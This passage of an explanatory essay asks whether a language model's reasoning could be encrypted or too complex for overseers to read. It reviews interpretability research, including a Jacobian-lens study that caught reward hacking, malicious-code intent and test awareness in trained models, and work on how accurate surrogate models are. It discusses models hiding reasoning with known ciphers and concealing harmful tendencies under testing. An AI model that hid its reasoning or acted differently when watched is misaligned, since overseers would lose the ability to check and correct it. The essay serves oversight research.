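A better argument is that training doesn't reward scrambling, because scrambling doesn't improve predictions and later layers would need extra neurons to undo it before they could use the results. If a network uses a variable, some part of the network can also read that variable quickly, so an inspector who has the weights already has the equivalent of the key. The developer also knows the random numbers used in training, whereas an eavesdropper never sees how the maker of a cipher chose the key.

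Being able to see all of an AI system's reasoning doesn't guarantee that an inspector could find the relevant part. An obfuscated program also contains everything it needs to run, yet its readers can't tell how it works. But known methods of obfuscation are elaborate and took cryptographers decades to develop, so it would be very surprising if training produced one by accident.

A capable model, however, could use a cipher that people have already invented, so the argument about bounded search does not apply here. Language models learn about cryptography from their training text, and the models that Fluri and colleagues tested understood it well enough to break dozens of schemes. If a model had some reason to keep its reasoning private, encryption would be a realistic danger for overseers who rely on what it writes.

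Unreadable reasoning is less of a danger when overseers can inspect the model's activations. While a model is encrypting or decrypting a message, the unencrypted message normally has to be present in some form inside the model. Homomorphic encryption is an exception, but running a large model that way would require enormously more computing.

A network can also be unreadable because it is complicated. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, patterns of activation that each correspond to one recognisable thing. If a model had ten million features and a person spent a minute on each, studying them all would take 19 years without a break. Spending a minute on every pair of features, to see how they interact, would take about 95 million years.

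Both tasks count as feasible in complexity theory, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of features or its square. Researchers already use software to label features, and faster computers and better tools will reduce the work further. The same improvements would do little to break a well-designed cipher. But an overseer who has to decide this week whether a model is safe to release may be no more able to finish these tasks in time than to break the cipher.

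### What researchers have been able to read

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to read some of the reasoning that a model doesn't write down. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and updates. The final version of this list determines which word the model is likely to produce next. A small change to the list in an earlier layer affects the final lists at that position and at later ones.

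Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures this effect and averages it over many positions in a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the list at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final list at the same or a later position. To read a list, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The top scores show which words the list makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates this general tendency from effects that occur only in one context.

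In one example, the researchers told Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted to five, but the lens showed words such as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". With other inputs, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, or an attempt to manipulate it in search results.

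The lens also detected signs of bad intentions in two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score answers during training, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model that tended to write malicious code. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that a model had realised it was being tested. When the researchers removed the activity corresponding to these words, the model sometimes revealed harmful tendencies it had not shown before.

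The patterns that the lens can read make up only a small part of a model's internal activity. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using these patterns, it still held normal conversations but lost its more advanced cognitive abilities. This is evidence that Claude's complex reasoning relies on the readable patterns, because blocking them should have made much less difference if that reasoning had mostly followed some other, unreadable route.

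The experiment can't rule out unreadable reasoning on tasks the researchers didn't try. The basic lens can show only concepts that match a single token, which is a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Because the researchers already knew how the two misbehaving models had been trained, we can't estimate from those cases how often the lens would reveal an aim nobody suspected.

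Many other interpretations of language models rely on a substitute. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) explains that researchers often train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model, then read features from the imitation. These features are a reliable guide to the model only if the imitation is accurate.

Ladner and Althoff measured this accuracy in several models, including GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For a range of inputs similar to a given sentence, they proved an upper limit on the largest difference between the imitation and the original. They also searched for inputs where the difference was large, which gave a lower limit on the largest difference. Both limits rose in GPT-2's later layers, so the imitations were less accurate there, perhaps too inaccurate to support meaningful interpretations.

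They then retrained one of the imitations to stay accurate over the whole range of inputs. This reduced the proven upper limit by about 90%, and the new imitation used an average of about 14 features at a time, 81% fewer than before. So at least some of the difficulty came from the tool and not from GPT-2. The proofs cover one layer at a time because the software that checks them can't yet handle a whole model.

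Nothing in these results suggests that training has encrypted anything. But when a tool can't interpret some of a model's activity, researchers can't immediately tell whether that activity is scrambled, complicated or unimportant. They can test its importance by removing it and seeing whether the model behaves differently. Telling whether it is scrambled or merely complicated is harder and may take years, because the best sign that it is merely complicated would be that better tools keep explaining more of it.
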